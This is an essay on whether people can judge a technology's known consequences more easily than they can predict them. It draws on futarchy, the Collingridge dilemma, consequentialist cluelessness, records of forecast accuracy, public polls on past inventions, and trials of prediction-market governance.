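# Judging whether a technology's known consequences are good

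## What the claim says and what it takes for granted

Anyone deciding whether to build, fund, restrict or ban a technology has to predict which outcomes it will lead to and how probable each one is, and also evaluate how good or bad each outcome would be if it occurred. Someone in the 1880s who wondered whether motor cars would fill the cities was making a prediction. We can evaluate whether a city full of motor cars is a good thing without any opinion on how likely such a city was. Prediction is mostly work for engineers, economists and social scientists. Evaluation raises questions in ethics, metaethics (the study of what moral judgments are and what could make them true) and the psychology of how people judge lives unlike their own.

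Many people who write about technology hold or assume the asymmetry claim, which is that evaluating a known outcome is much easier than predicting it. An outcome is known when we have a description of it and don't have to guess what will happen. On this view, the trouble with new technologies is that we cannot see where they lead, and anyone who could see it would also be able to say whether to welcome it. The claim is appealing because people can tell that a famine is bad without a specialist's help, while even specialists can fail to predict one.

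### Who relies on it

The economist Robin Hanson states the claim most plainly in *Futarchy*, a manifesto for a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets pick the policies that speculators expect to raise it. To settle the bets, someone has to judge how the country fared. Hanson thinks this is "not that hard" because, after the fact, one can tell rich, satisfied nations from poor, miserable ones. He writes that gross domestic product may already be a good enough measure, and that representatives could improve on it by adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. A longer paper on the same proposal, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, lists the ease of telling such nations apart as one of three assumptions that make the scheme attractive. Hanson also finds it hard to imagine countries adopting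 harmful policies nearly as often if everyone knew what the experts know about their consequences. This is the asymmetry claim applied to politics.

He gives his reasons in a blog post, *Beware Value Talk*. Values, he writes, are about "us and what we want", and facts are about everything else. He argues that in the vast majority of decisions people have a good rough idea of what they want, so most of the remaining work is finding out the facts. He invites readers to check this against their own last ten decisions. When people do need to learn their values, he says, they learn more by trying things and noticing how they feel than by talking. Elsewhere he estimates, without reporting any measurement, that the best mix for making effective decisions gives over 90% of the attention to facts, at every level from the family to the nation.

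An obvious objection is that people argue about values all the time, which would be odd if the answers came easily. He replies that talking about values lets people display their loyalties and the norms they support, so the amount of such talk doesn't show that anyone finds the questions hard. That may well be right. The ten-decisions test is weaker, because most people's last ten decisions concern meals, errands and work, where they have met the possible outcomes many times before. That sample leaves out the case at issue, a technology nobody has lived with. One reader, commenting under *Beware Value Talk*, found a further gap, since in politics "our" wants include what is good for other people, and nobody can find that out by trying things and seeing how they feel.

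Other writers rely on the claim less openly, by placing all the difficulty in predicting a technology's consequences and controlling it. David Collingridge, who worked in science and technology studies, set out the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time they can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. Changing its design and use would have been simple in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Everyone can see these problems now that the car is hard to change.

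Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reports the two conditions that Collingridge thought necessary for avoiding a technology's harmful effects: people must know that the technology has or will have such effects, and they must be able to change it. Knowing that an effect is harmful requires both predicting it and evaluating it, and the dilemma covers only the prediction. Collingridge's remedy also depends on evaluation. He preferred decisions that are "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost, but to discover a mistake they need a standard for what counts as one.

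Croy criticizes Collingridge's remedy, corrigibility. He argues that it costs money and that, without some ability to predict, nobody in 1908 could have said how much to spend on it to guard against air pollution. He thinks Collingridge should have recommended keeping desirable options open, and he allows that the decisions which do this "may be easily identified in retrospect". So Croy, too, assumes that hindsight settles the matter. In the rest of Collingridge's work, the choice between technological paths also involves competing visions of their purposes and benefits, but Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite the dilemma engage little with that work.

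James Lenman's paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) raises a more radical worry about foresight. It attacks consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, a handout for an ethics course, sets out the argument in steps. Many acts affect which people will later exist, and these acts have vast effects that no one can trace. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the actual ones. If rightness depends on actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right or wrong, even when the act is Hitler starting the Holocaust. But we can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

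Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts part of this. She rejects the hope that remote effects die away, and also the hope that the good and bad ones cancel. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That delay changes which children some of them conceive, and each of those children goes on to do a lifetime of things that a different child would not have done. The more effects there are, the further from zero their sum is likely to be, just as in a random walk whose steps are +1 or −1 with equal chance, the expected distance from zero after *n* steps grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. She concludes that for any two acts, nobody can be much more than 50% confident which will in fact turn out better.

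Expected consequences are different. If we have no more reason to think that some distant tyrant will follow from helping the old lady than from walking past her, we should give both possibilities equal probability, and they cancel out when we compare the two acts. Greaves argues that this reasoning does not apply in "complex" cases, where we have real grounds for expecting a lasting effect but those grounds conflict. Joanna Burch-Brown had already replied to Lenman in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, whatever any single act may lead to. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases.

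Nearly all of this is about foresight. Greaves writes V(A₁) − V(A₂) for the difference in goodness between the consequences of two acts and asks what we can know about it. She assumes that a complete history of the world would have a V and that we could recognise it, which is no fault in a paper about foresight. Questions of evaluation still arise, though. Saving children from malaria might leave a population permanently larger, and two people who agreed on that forecast could disagree about whether the larger population would be good. Joe Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, comes closest to making the assumption explicit. He considers "closed scenarios", cases whose description rules out any massive branching of effects, and points out that if such cases are possible, consequentialists can evaluate acts in them. This leaves open whether the evaluation would be easy.

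Brad Allenby's *It's Impossible To Predict Whether a Technology Will Be a "Good" or "Bad" Thing* (2011), a contribution to a *Slate* debate on human enhancement, gives two different reasons why technologies are hard to judge. The main one is that we cannot foresee their consequences. Gottlieb Daimler could not have looked at his engine in 1885 and worried about the climate. Allenby grants that if we really could know how an enhancement would turn out, a response now might be appropriate. Yet he also asks whether the railroads, which in his account destroyed a rural America and much of the ecology of the Midwest, were good or bad, and he thinks such questions generally have no rigorous answer. He can argue that it is too early to judge Facebook's part in the Arab Spring, but that argument is weak for the railroads. Historians know a great deal about what the railroads did, so if the question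 is still hard, better forecasting would not have made it easier.

### What an error in either judgment does

Decision theory combines the two judgments in one sum. Under its orthodox version, expected utility theory, a person facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. For an option *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

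EV(a) = Σₒ P(o|a) × V(o)

P(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* if one chooses *a*, and it comes from prediction. V(o) is the value of *o*, and it comes from evaluation. The listed outcomes must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility.

Suppose a drug removes the need for sleep. In outcome A, people spend the extra hours on leisure. In outcome B, work expands to fill the night. Taking the world without the drug as 0, a government values A at +10 and B at −5, and gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The expected value of allowing the drug is then (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −5) = 4 − 3 = +1, which is narrowly in favour. The table shows the effect of changing one judgment at a time.

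| | P(A) | P(B) | V(A) | V(B) | EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.4 | 0.6 | +10 | −5 | +1 |
| A less probable | 0.2 | 0.8 | +10 | −5 | −2 |
| B judged worse | 0.4 | 0.6 | +10 | −8 | −0.8 |

Either change turns a yes into a no, and smaller ones would too. The decision flips once P(A) falls below one third or V(B) falls below about −6.7. The effect of a forecasting error depends on the values, because an error in P(A) moves the result by the size of the error times the gap between the two values, here 15 points. The effect of an evaluation error depends on the probabilities, because an error in V(B) moves the result by the size of the error times the probability of B, here 0.6.

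None of this shows which judgment is easier. That depends on how large people's errors in each usually are, which the formula doesn't include. There is also no obvious way to compare an error of 0.07 in a probability with an error of 1.7 points in a value.

The example exposes a weakness in Hanson's comparison of nations. To tell a rich, satisfied country from a poor, miserable one, a judge only has to rank two very different outcomes. To decide about the sleep drug, a judge also has to estimate how good or bad each effect is. Even if everyone involved agreed that leisure is good and working all night is bad, the decision would still depend on whether the night work is a −5 or a −8.

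### What would make evaluation easy

"Easy" could mean that people are likely to get an evaluation right, that they need little expertise or effort to reach one, or that they will agree about it. A judgment can be easy in one of these senses and fail badly in another. Allenby recalls the view, prevalent through much of history, that humanity consisted of "people" and "barbarians", and that there was no need to treat barbarians like people. Those who held this view presumably found it effortless and met little dissent from anyone whose opinion they counted, but hardly anyone would now call it correct.

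Hanson proposes that voters, who need no special knowledge, say through their representatives what they want, while speculators bet money on how to get it. This division of labour makes sense if people can form their values with little effort, but it gives no independent reason to think that the voters' values are right.

Commentators disagree about whether people who shared the same facts would reach agreement. *What Fuels the Fighting*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, quotes the journalist Robert Wright's view that the world's gravest conflicts are over disputed facts rather than values. If so, people who shared the facts would mostly agree. But *Hanson's Mistake*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes Hanson telling his health economics students that data will not change their policy opinions, because values apparently determine most such opinions almost entirely. Caplan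 calls that summary of the research "at best misleading". These are passing remarks by three commentators and prove little, but Hanson's is awkward for him. If opinions on health policy follow values that closely, telling everyone the consequences would leave much of the disagreement in place. Allenby imagines a plainer case, an enhancement that a majority accepts and a minority finds absolutely reprehensible. Nothing in his description requires the two groups to expect different results.

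Getting it right is the hardest of these notions to define, because it depends on what there is to be right about. Some philosophers hold that value is independent of anyone's attitudes. On this view, an outcome could be bad even if everyone living in it and everyone observing it approved. Evaluating an outcome then means trying to discover a fact, and people's confidence in their verdict is weak evidence that they have found it. A forecast of how many cars there will be in 1950 can be checked in 1950, but there is no similar date for checking the judgment that having so many cars is bad.

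Others hold that value depends on attitudes, and Hanson's "what we want" fits here. On this view, an evaluation is correct if it matches the relevant attitudes. This helps the asymmetry claim, since people have some access to what they want, but they can still make many mistakes, for example about how they would feel after a year without sleep. Anyone who holds this view must also say whose attitudes count, and whether these are the attitudes people have today or their idealised values, the ones they would hold with full information and sound reflection. And in techno-moral change, where a technology helps to alter the values themselves, the attitudes that an evaluation must match also change.

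### How much a "known" outcome includes

The word "known" in the claim is also vague. A description of the sleepless society might give only outward facts, such as hours worked, wages, GDP, accident rates, how many people take the drug, and what the streets are like at four in the morning. A fuller description would also convey what it is like to live there, without sleep to separate one day from the next or to let a bad mood pass. An even fuller one would add what the inhabitants value. They may have come to prize unbroken effort and see idleness as a vice, or they may be protective of their free nights.

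How plausible the asymmetry claim is depends heavily on which description of the outcome its defender has in mind. A judge given only the outward facts has to work out what the life would be like, and may get it wrong. If the description also covers the experience, she is spared that task, but someone else has to predict the experience of people who do not yet exist, which is far harder than predicting their working hours. Each addition to the description leaves more to predict and less to evaluate. A description that included how good the outcome was would leave nothing to evaluate, which would make the claim true by definition. Anyone comparing the two tasks fairly has to fix the description first, then ask how hard it is to predict that much and how hard it is to evaluate it. An outsider given even the fullest of the three descriptions, who knows that the inhabitants love their sleepless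 lives, still has to decide whether to judge by their values or her own.

A similar problem arises in the philosophy of science when deciding which experiments to run. In *Scientific Promise*, Fischer (2026) uses a sum of the same form as the one above, but replaces V(o) with the gain in knowledge from each possible result. Fischer separates three kinds of uncertainty. Outcome uncertainty is about which result an experiment will give. Modal uncertainty is about which results are possible, and so which ones the sum should include. For example, nobody had listed X-rays as a possible result before Röntgen found them. Value uncertainty is about how much a result will be worth once scientists have it.

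Fischer finds value uncertainty the hardest of these to control, although the asymmetry claim would suggest that it is the mildest. Experimenters can reduce outcome uncertainty by designing an experiment so that they learn something from every foreseeable result, as physicists did in the search for the Higgs boson. They can also prepare for surprises by building instruments that are sensitive to many things. But they have few ways to guard against a change in how they will value the result. This shows that a result can match its forecast exactly while its value remains in doubt. It does not measure how often people misjudge technologies, because it concerns what scientists can control and the value of knowledge.

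According to Fischer, that can happen in two ways. Scientists may learn more about the result. For example, the discovery of the Higgs boson confirmed the standard theory of particle physics but disappointed many physicists, who had hoped for signs of something beyond it. Or the standards may change, sometimes because of the experiment. Galileo's telescope observations were not worth pursuing by the standards of Aristotelian physics, but they helped to overthrow it and were worth pursuing by the standards of the physics that replaced it.

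## How well people predict consequences and how well they judge them

If people find it much easier to judge known outcomes than to predict them, forecasters should often have been wrong about new technologies, and people who have lived with those technologies should have little trouble saying whether they were good. Researchers have checked old forecasts against what happened, and pollsters have asked the public to judge the inventions of the past century.

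### How old forecasts turned out

People began predicting the telephone's social effects almost as soon as Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876. Ithiel de Sola Pool, who directed MIT's Research Program on Communications Policy, studied the predictions made from then until the Second World War, first in an essay, "Foresight and Hindsight: The Case of the Telephone", and then in a book, *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He asked which forecasts had been good, which had gone wrong, and why. Journalists and reformers had made forecasts that now look naive, such as that the telephone would defeat crime, but the people who built the system and the experts on policing had made no such promises. Pool was more disturbed that historians and social scientists had produced very few significant forecasts of the telephone's social effects, or even analyses of them afterwards.

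Some old forecasts are hard to mark as right or wrong. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* recalls that many people in the late nineteenth century expected the telephone to become a broadcasting medium. In 1876 Bell impressed the judges at an exhibition with a recitation of Hamlet's soliloquy, and in 1893 an entrepreneur in Hungary founded a telephone newspaper that offered news, stock prices, concerts and lectures and grew to more than six thousand subscribers. The forecasters were right that households would want entertainment from a distance but wrong about which device would supply it, since radio soon did so better.

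Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, calculated a proper hit rate for a later set of forecasts. They come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate every item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 "just wrong", and a 5 that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

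Judges rated about 45% of the forecasts from *The Year 2000* as correct. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the best and worst of them. The judges gave high ratings to the forecasts of cheap, high-capacity communication and pervasive use of computers in business, and the lowest ratings to those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Around 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or less in every other field. Albright attributes this to the steady improvement and falling price of computers, a trend that was already obvious in 1967 and continued. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence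 on accuracy.

The 45% is hard to interpret. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we cannot tell how surprising each forecast seemed at the time. Many forecasts were also vague, so deciding thirty years later whether they had come true took judgment. The judges differed greatly in how many of the 100 they thought had come true, and they disagreed most over items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

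The larger problem is that Kahn and Wiener were mostly predicting inventions, while the asymmetry claim is about consequences. Someone could have foreseen every device on the list without knowing how people would live with them. The evidence on social effects is mainly single cases. Caslon Analytics' *Forecasting*, a guide to writing on the subject, asserts that predictions of what technologies would lead to have been even worse than predictions of the technologies themselves, but it gives examples rather than a count. In one example, the sociologist William Ogburn traced the likely effects of aviation in 1946 across 21 areas of life, from religion to marketing. He expected slightly fewer births, because families had put off having children to afford a car and would do the same to afford an aircraft. His reasoning was sensible, but it wrongly assumed that ordinary families would soon buy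 aircraft.

Tom Forester made a similar complaint about information technology in a 1992 article that Elon University quotes in its collection of old predictions. Several well-known futurists had promised push-button voting and electronic town meetings. Forester replied that turnout was still falling, and he cited a study of 13 experiments in "teledemocracy" that found only a marginal effect on participation. A forecast of effects can fail even when the technology arrives, because people may not use it as the forecaster expected.

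A hit rate also leaves out everything that no one thought to forecast. In *Asking the wrong questions*, Evans (2017) says his grandfather predicted half of the modern world but could not imagine, in the 1950s, why his own daughter wanted to work. Science fiction of that decade has robots and interstellar liners, but passengers still queue for paper tickets. Evans thinks that when technology changes fundamentally, people make predictions about the wrong things. Because these omissions don't lower anyone's score, people probably predict less well than their scores indicate.

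### What people say about technologies they have lived with

In April and May 1999, interviewers for Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999) asked 1,546 Americans whether various changes from the past hundred years had been for the better, had been for the worse, or hadn't made much difference. Each item went to about half of them. The table gives a selection of the answers, in percent.

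| Change | Better | Worse | Not much difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| The automobile | 91 | 6 | 3 |
| The computer | 87 | 8 | 2 |
| Television | 73 | 21 | 4 |
| Growth of the suburbs | 52 | 21 | 21 |
| Nuclear energy | 48 | 30 | 14 |
| Wide use of credit cards | 22 | 68 | 7 |
| Nuclear weapons | 19 | 63 | 11 |

Respondents were almost unanimous about the radio. They agreed much less about nuclear energy, which Americans had also lived with for decades, so long acquaintance doesn't always produce a consensus. Oddly, more than two thirds of respondents thought the wide use of credit cards was a change for the worse, even though the cards spread because people chose to carry them.

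The answers about the car are also odd when compared with those about the suburbs. In the half of the sample that judged both, 91% approved of the car, but only 52% approved of the growth of the suburbs, which the car did much to cause. A respondent could consistently give both answers by thinking that the car's other benefits outweigh the sprawl. But the results do suggest that people asked about "the automobile" don't add up its consequences. They may be evaluating the machine, or their own car.

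Judgments also vary between groups. *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* (1999), Pew Research Center's commentary on the same survey, reports that 63% of suburban residents thought the growth of the suburbs was a good thing, compared with 42% of rural residents. Parents with children under 18 were less likely than other people to view television favorably (66% against 78%). The cloning of sheep was then only a few years old, and 62% of women but only 36% of men thought it was a change for the worse. The percentages don't show whether parents notice effects of television that other people miss or care more about the same effects, though either may be true.

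YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* (2026) reports a similar spread in a more recent survey, conducted online in February and March 2026 with 2,177 adult US citizens. Of these, 77% said that computers had had a positive effect on society, 65% said so of the internet, 61% of smartphones and 56% of television. Only 26% said so of social media, and 53% called its effect negative. For artificial intelligence, which the public has used for a much shorter time, 29% called the effect positive and 43% negative. In an earlier poll of 7,481 adults, YouGov asked about humanity rather than society, and 64% thought the invention of the internet a positive development, while 38% said the same of social media.

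Respondents rated social media more favorably when asked about its effect on themselves. In the full results of YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 35% reported a positive effect on their own lives and 30% a negative one. People can report a personal benefit and still think that social media harms society without being confused, just as users can prefer a world without the platform they use. The question "is this technology good?" therefore has at least two answers, and a pollster can get either by changing a few words. Likewise, the fall in television's approval from 73% in 1999 to 56% in 2026 is weak evidence of a change in opinion, because Pew and YouGov asked different questions.

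All of these questions were also fairly easy, because respondents only had to say whether a technology was good or bad, or at most add "very" or "somewhat". As with Hanson's comparison of nations, that is not enough to make a decision. A government deciding how much to spend on railways instead of roads needs to know how good the car has been, which a 91% approval rate does not measure.

### Hard and soft impacts

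The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra's distinction between "hard" and "soft" impacts of technology helps explain why the verdicts are firm in some cases and not in others. An impact is hard if people can measure it, nearly everyone accepts that it is a harm, and the technology causes it directly. His standard examples are poisoning, explosions and pollution. Soft impacts are changes in habits, relations and meanings, and they fail at least one of these conditions. For example, if the internet makes people less able to concentrate, the size of the effect is difficult to measure, some will reply that they have merely learned to read differently, and users partly caused the change by how they chose to use the internet.

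The distinction between hard and soft impacts is one of degree, and an impact can be hard in one respect and soft in another. Scientists may be able to calculate the chance that a genetically modified plant will spread in the wild while people disagree about whether its spreading would matter. Which impacts count as hard also changes over time. Swierstra notes that people long treated "unnatural" as a clear objection to a product and hardly noticed whether it was sustainable, and that engineers and policymakers now do the reverse. He sees the distinction as partly a tactic that officials and companies use to decide which effects they will answer for.

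Swierstra says everyone takes the main evaluative question about hard impacts as already answered, since no sane person thinks that hurting people is good. The remaining questions are largely factual ones about how probable and how large the harm is, and whether the technology causes it. In his view, then, the asymmetry claim holds for hard impacts, but he thinks it fails for soft impacts because people disagree about whether the change is good at all. Sometimes two values they already hold conflict, as privacy and security do in arguments over surveillance. In other cases, such as the contraceptive pill, the technology leads people to question the standards themselves.

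Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good example of a hard impact. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans because they were stable and didn't burn. Swierstra says they looked harmless until scientists established the harm with the help of large-scale computing. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. For more than a decade the dispute was largely about facts and costs. Producers questioned the chemistry and warned that substitutes would be expensive, but nobody claimed that more skin cancer would be acceptable in itself. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and every country eventually joined.

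This is about the strongest case for the asymmetry claim. Once the facts were established, governments agreed quickly by the standards of international treaties. But values played some part in the earlier dispute. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 on incomplete evidence, while most European governments held back with the same evidence. Governments on both sides had to decide how much to pay to avoid a harm that might not be real, and who should have to prove the case. Swierstra lists such questions among the ethical problems that hard impacts raise, along with how to weigh risks against benefits and share both fairly. He calls these problems second-order, but they can be most of the difficulty for someone who has to make the decision, as the sleep-drug example showed.

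The claim that people find hard impacts easy to evaluate is also somewhat circular, because an impact only counts as hard if nearly everyone already agrees that it is a harm. It would be more informative to know what share of a technology's important effects are hard. Swierstra thinks this share is falling in rich societies, partly because people whose basic needs are met care more about friendship, self-esteem and self-development, and partly because newer technologies work closer to the body and mind. He offers these as hypotheses and doesn't count any effects. They fit YouGov's results fairly well, since social media, whose effects are mostly soft, gets far more mixed answers than the computer.

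### Comparing the two records

Comparing Albright's 45% with Pew's 96% does not confirm the asymmetry claim, because the 45% measures accuracy and the 96% measures agreement. A closer comparison to Pew's figure is how sure the forecasters were in 1967. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of their 100 innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers some more charitable readings of this passage and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. If we measured agreement, as Pew did for the radio, Kahn and Wiener's predictions would have looked nearly as easy as the public's evaluations until someone checked them after 2000.

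If value depends on people's attitudes, the approval of 91% of the people who live with cars is good evidence that cars are good. But that evidence is incomplete, because the sample didn't include people killed by cars or the later generations who will live with the changed climate.

The choice of cases can also bias the comparison. A forecasting researcher interviewed in Wharton Magazine's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* warns that intractable questions can make forecasters look very bad and easy ones can make them look very good. The same goes for evaluators. A pollster will find near-unanimity about the radio but disagreement about fertility drugs, where Pew found 43% for and 32% against.

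People also remember a biased selection of examples. They enjoy stories about experts who failed to see the future, and some of the best are false or doubtful. Caslon Analytics's list of blunders includes Bill Gates's supposed 1981 remark that 640K of computer memory ought to be enough for anybody, but Scientific American found no evidence that he said it, and he denies it. IBM disputes the story that Thomas Watson foresaw a world market for five computers. It traces the legend to his son's account of a sales trip on which the company had hoped for five orders for one machine and got 18. Dan Luu scored the past predictions of well-known futurists and found that those with poor records were similarly selective, often advertising a few hits or near-hits and never examining their misses. The examples that make evaluation look easy, such as famines and poisonings, probably also come to mind because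 they are so clear.

Hindsight also makes outcomes seem more predictable than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about unfamiliar historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and gave some of them an ending. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who were given none did. This happened even when the ending was false, and even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. So people looking back at the telephone will tend to think that its success was foreseeable and that William Orton, the president of Western Union, was a fool to turn down Bell's patents for $100,000.

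On its own, this bias should make prediction seem easier than it was, which works against the asymmetry claim. But a similar bias may make evaluation seem easier than it was. Now that governments have phased out CFCs, protecting the ozone layer seems obviously worth the cost of new refrigerators, and we easily forget that people once argued over the price. Fischhoff's experiments were about probabilities, so extending them to evaluations is a guess, though I think most readers who try to remember how an old controversy felt at the time will find it plausible.

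The last difficulty is that people can use a technology for a century without knowing what it has done. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the problem of causal imputation, which means deciding how far to attribute a consequence to a particular action when many other causes were at work. Healy's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* gives the example of structures built to stop beach erosion. People who know the coast well still dispute when and where these structures make the erosion worse. Researchers can't measure what cars did to the United States the way they measure a drug's effects in a trial, because there is no otherwise identical country that never had cars to compare it with.

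Power door locks show how lopsided the resulting evidence can be. Healy quotes the historian Edward Tenner, who says that they helped to triple or quadruple the number of drivers locked out of their cars over two decades, at a cost of $400 million a year. People can count lockouts, but a robbery that a locked door prevented leaves no trace, so nobody can simply count those and set them against the cost. Pool came to much the same view of the telephone after years of studying it in hindsight. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", he wrote, in a passage that American Heritage quotes.

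This matters for the surveys, because "a change for the better" means better than what would have happened otherwise. Respondents who imagined coal-fired power stations supplying the electricity instead would have had a reason to approve of nuclear energy that those who imagined people using less electricity would not. Pew did not ask which alternative respondents had in mind, so the 48% who approved and the 30% who disapproved may have disagreed about what is good, or they may have compared nuclear energy with different alternatives.

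## Whether facts and values can be judged separately

People's answers to Pew about nuclear energy may reflect a mix of disagreements about facts and disagreements about values. The asymmetry claim assumes that people can judge the two separately. If they cannot evaluate an outcome without relying on their predictions, or predict one without relying on their values, it makes little sense to call either task easier than the other.

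### How futarchy divides the work

Futarchy, the form of government that Hanson proposes, goes unusually far in giving judgments about facts and values to different people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as a system for combining values and information, and said he wants to replace only the part that handles information.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to allow the sleep drug. Under the scheme that Hanson sets out, its elected representatives have already defined national welfare as a number, W, between 0 and 1, and have set up agencies to measure it in later years. Speculators trade contracts that will pay W dollars, on the understanding that these trades only count if the drug becomes legal. Nobody gains or loses otherwise, so traders only have to think about the futures in which it does. If the price settles at 62 cents, they expect welfare to be about 0.62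 in those futures. In a parallel market the trades only count if the drug stays illegal, and there the price might settle at 60 cents. A new policy becomes law when the prices clearly show that

E[W | N] > E[W | Q]

where E[W | N] is expected welfare given the new policy and E[W | Q] is expected welfare given the status quo. Here 0.62 beats 0.60, so the drug becomes legal. The government calls off every trade in the other market, and both sides keep what they had before. If the agencies later report that welfare was 0.70, a speculator who bought at 62 cents makes 8 cents on each contract.

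A conditional price can mislead people about what a policy would cause. Hanson gives the example of a company that uses conditional markets for advice on whether to dismiss its chief executive. If the board knows more than the traders, its decision to keep him suggests good news. Traders may therefore value the stock more highly if he stays, even when their own information suggests that he should go. Hanson proposes either having the insiders trade too or having the prices determine the decision within a short, fixed period.

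Hanson is more cautious here than elsewhere about whether voters have the easier job. He writes that if values change more slowly than beliefs about policy, and if value judgments require less expertise, the democratic part of government could reasonably be slower and less expert than it is today. He doesn't argue for either condition there, and the list of things his representatives would have to decide gives some reason to doubt that value judgments require less expertise.

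### What the representatives would have to settle

Hanson's simplest measure of welfare is an average of the square root of GDP over the indefinite future, discounted by a few percent a year. Even this measure involves several value judgments. At a discount rate of 3%, welfare a hundred years from now counts for about a twentieth as much as welfare today. The square root means that an extra dollar counts for less as a country gets richer. A slightly more complex version adds up the square roots of each group's income, so the distribution of income matters as well as the total.

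That choice alone can decide whether a policy is approved. If the sleep drug raised the income of people who take it from 100 to 144 and lowered the income of people who can't take it from 64 to 25, total income would rise from 164 to 169. But the sum of the square roots of the incomes would fall from 10 + 8 = 18 to 12 + 5 = 17. Speculators who agreed on all these figures would approve the drug if welfare were defined as total income and reject it if welfare were defined as the sum of the square roots.

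The representatives would also have to decide whose welfare counts. Hanson suggests, as one possibility, giving any person anywhere a weight of 10% and giving allies, possible children and likely migrants a weight of 50%. He also mentions animals, and thinks that how to count population changes from births and migration may be among the hardest choices. The government could protect basic rights by counting violations and giving them a large negative weight. It could protect the beauty of city centres by paying several independent commissions to rank them and using the median ranking. Nobody could collect on a bet about the end of the world, so the measure might also need to include official estimates of how likely various catastrophes had been. The definition of what the country values would then include estimates of probability.

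Hanson expects representatives to build the measure gradually. They would start with something like GDP, and anyone proposing a change would point to real or hypothetical choices where the new definition gives a better answer than the old one. This is a sensible way to find out what people value, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right cases. For example, legislators would have had no reason to ask how much a quiet night is worth before anyone had imagined a sleep drug.

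Hanson calls the resulting mistakes "bugs", meaning unintended consequences of oversimplifying our values. He proposes a veto, under which a policy fails if another market clearly estimates that it would lower welfare as the representatives will define it after some delay, such as a year. Someone who spots a bug can then make money by betting that the representatives will agree and fix it. But this turns an evaluation into a prediction, because speculators have to forecast what the representatives will come to value. It also only works for bugs that the representatives will recognise within that delay.

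The scheme also needs a boundary between ends and means. Representatives who wanted a road could define welfare to include a large bonus for building it, and speculators would then have to agree that building it raises welfare. Hanson would have courts strike down such definitions, but he also allows the welfare measure to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. If representatives included a heavy penalty for the sale of sleep drugs in the measure, a court would have to decide whether they objected to the drugs in themselves or were using the definition to win an argument about consequences.

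The evaluative half of futarchy is therefore a large technical job, and the people doing it would keep needing information about which outcomes are coming. This does not show that judgments of fact and value are inseparable.

### What happened when organisations tried it

In *My Best Idea* (2026), written thirty years after he first posted the proposal, Hanson says it has been hard to find organisations willing to try it because their decision-making is usually quite political. He adds that some trials have begun in the last few years. Several are in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), cryptocurrency organisations whose members run them through online votes and software. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, a 2026 report by the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy, puts the money controlled by such markets at $50.5 million across 22 DAOs.

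One of these organisations, MetaDAO, adopts a proposal if its "pass" contracts trade at least 3% above its "fail" contracts over the betting period. Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, an enthusiastic newsletter article, reports that the market once approved destroying some of MetaDAO's tokens against the wishes of its own team. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) concludes that market-based voting seems well suited to MetaDAO, which mainly aims to maximise the value of its token, but that its suitability for other kinds of governance is debatable. When members mostly want the price to rise, they have very little left to evaluate. When a decision affects more than a price, it matters a great deal who chooses the measure, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of parties might determine the values built into a futarchy decision, even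 if members approve it in a routine vote.

Optimism, another cryptocurrency organisation, ran a better-documented trial from March to June 2025. The forecasters in a futarchy contest and Optimism's usual grants council each picked five projects from the same list of 22. The goal was to increase "total value locked" on Optimism's family of networks. Total value locked is roughly the value of the assets that users have deposited in a project's software. The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left about 430 forecasters. They used play money to bet on how much each project's total would rise in 84 days if it received a grant.

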